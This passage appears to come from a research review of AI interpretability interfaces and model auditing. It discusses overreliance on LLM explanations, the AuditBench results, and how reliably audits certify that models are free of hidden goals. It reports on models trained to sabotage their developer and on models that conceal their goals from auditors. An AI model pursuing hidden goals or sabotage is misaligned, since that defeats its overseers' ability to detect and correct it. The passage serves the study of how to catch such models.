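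The figures for resisting bad advice are noisy because the AI was wrong on only about three of the ten applicants, and many people had made the same mistake themselves, but the drop from 57% to 11% is too large to ignore. He et al. suggest that interactive explanations give people an illusion of understanding, and that a fluent chat strengthens it. However, most of the increase in agreement appeared already with the dashboard, so conversation is not the main cause.

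*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes work by Kim and colleagues in which a language model's explanations made people rely more on its answers, whether the answers were right or wrong. People relied less on the wrong answers when they saw sources or inconsistencies. The paper also describes a study in which confidence scores made people's trust better match the system's reliability but did not improve their decisions. People can also trust AI too little. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites a study in which users kept rejecting AI advice even when it came with explanations.

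Participants in the study by He et al. could compare each explanation with an applicant's income or credit history. Overreliance could be worse with a verbalizer, because its users have nothing as familiar to compare with a claim about activations.

### Forming hypotheses and certifying a model

An investigator can use an interface to form hypotheses about a model or to certify that the model is free of some problem. Forming hypotheses requires much less of the interface. It must sometimes point to a true cause that the investigator would otherwise have missed, and the investigator must be able to check its suggestions easily. AuditBench mostly tests hypothesis formation, since an agent succeeds even if nine of its ten guesses are wrong.

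Karvonen and colleagues doubt that auditors often need this kind of help. They expect a frontier model to guess roughly the right cause of most unexpected behaviours within 10 to 100 attempts. Picking the right guess is harder, and the tools didn't help with that in their own test. They accept that interfaces can be valuable for scanning many conversations for unnoticed problems, because the auditor then has no behaviour to describe to a chatbot.

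An audit's usefulness for certifying models depends on how often it misses problems. Suppose 10% of models have a hidden goal, and an audit finds it in 15% of those models and never raises a false alarm. A model that passes still has an 8.6% chance of having a hidden goal, only slightly less than the 10% chance before the audit. If the audit found 90% of hidden goals, the chance would fall to 1.1%.

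Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) ran a test closer to certification. A person working with an automated auditing agent examined five models, identified the three that Anthropic researchers had trained to sabotage the company, and did not flag the two harmless ones. These three models had not been trained to hide their behaviour. The sample was also small, and a method that catches only half of such models would still catch all three one time in eight.

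Models that conceal their goals matter most for certification, and current tools do worst on them. On AuditBench's hardest group, agents found the hidden behaviour in 22.2% of runs, averaged across tools. The benchmark has no harmless models, so it can't measure how often agents would wrongly flag one. An auditor who certifies a model should therefore report how often the same procedure finds planted problems in models trained to hide them, and how often it flags models that have none.
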